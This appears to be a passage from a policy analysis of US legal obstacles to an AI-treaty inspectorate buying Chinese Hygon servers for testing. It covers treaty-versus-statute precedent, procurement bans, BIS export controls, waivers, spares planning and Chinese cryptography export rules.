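Under the US Constitution, a treaty and a federal statute have equal standing. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), the Supreme Court held that when they conflict, the later one prevails, provided the treaty can take effect without further legislation. Many treaties need such legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a treaty may bind the United States internationally but have no direct force in American courts until Congress implements it.

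An AI treaty that only said each side "shall permit verification" would probably not override Section 5949. A court would look for a way to obey both and could easily find one, since the government might inspect with other suppliers' hardware or use a waiver. A new statute would be much safer. It could let the inspectorate buy and use named Chinese equipment for verification "notwithstanding" Sections 889 and 5949, and require it to keep the equipment off other government networks. A statute needs a majority in each house of Congress, whereas a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate.

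An agreement the President made without Congress could not override either statute. He could still ease the export controls considerably, because the Entity List and General Prohibition 10 are regulations that the Commerce Department can change. BIS recently suspended the Affiliates Rule, for example, after a trade agreement with China, and later extended the suspension to match a two-month extension of the trade truce. The executive branch can therefore relax export rules quickly for diplomatic reasons, but an inspectorate would want permission that doesn't expire whenever trade talks fail.

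### Fifty Hygon servers for a laboratory

Suppose the State Department houses the inspectorate, and in spring 2027 it decides to buy 50 Hygon servers for a laboratory in Virginia. It wants to test the processors, so it orders the servers without DCUs. The purchase might go as follows:

1. The contract excludes network parts from Huawei and ZTE, and the company running the laboratory confirms that it doesn't rely on such equipment elsewhere. This deals with Section 889, unless the Secretary of Defense has extended it to Hygon's products.
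2. BIS confirms in writing that the purchase doesn't violate General Prohibition 10. The letter should cover transport, storage and use, because the prohibition lists each of them.
3. The servers arrive before 23 December 2027. The inspectorate can then keep them under Section 5949 even if some of their chips come from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC.
4. The laboratory connects them only to each other and loads no real government data, so the FIPS rules have little to apply to.

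If delivery slips to January 2028, the department must show that the servers contain no banned chips, use the draft rule's temporary exception if the final rule keeps it, or get a waiver. The Secretary of State can waive the ban for his own department for two years at a time. He can't waive it for other agencies, so a laboratory run by another agency would have to seek a waiver from that agency's head or from an official who can waive the ban for every agency.

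If 5 per cent of the servers fail each year, the laboratory will lose seven or eight in three years. It can't send them back to Hygon for repair without a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. The laboratory should order 58 at the start and take the broken ones apart for study.

The hardest problem would arise if the laboratory found a security flaw, such as one that lets the host read a guest's memory. Hygon would need the details to write a fix, but sending it unpublished technical details may require an export licence. Publishing the details would remove that obstacle, but it would also show every operator how to exploit the flaw before a fix existed. The inspectorate should therefore ask for a licence to report flaws to Hygon when it asks BIS about the purchase, rather than waiting until it has an urgent flaw to report.

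Chinese export controls could stop the servers from leaving China. Article 28 of the Cryptography Law provides for controls on exports of commercial cryptography that affects national security, the public interest or China's international obligations. It exempts mass-market consumer products, but a server with a built-in TCM is unlikely to qualify. The control list that China issued in December 2020 includes security chips and key management products above certain technical thresholds, so Hygon might need a licence from the Commerce Ministry. The choice of American contractor could also matter, because in April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 US companies, including Sierra Nevada Corporation and Cubic. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that China has suspended this ban for two more months from 10 November 2026, but exporters still have to apply for a licence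 for each of those customers. An agreement could require China to license a fixed number of servers for the laboratory by a set date.
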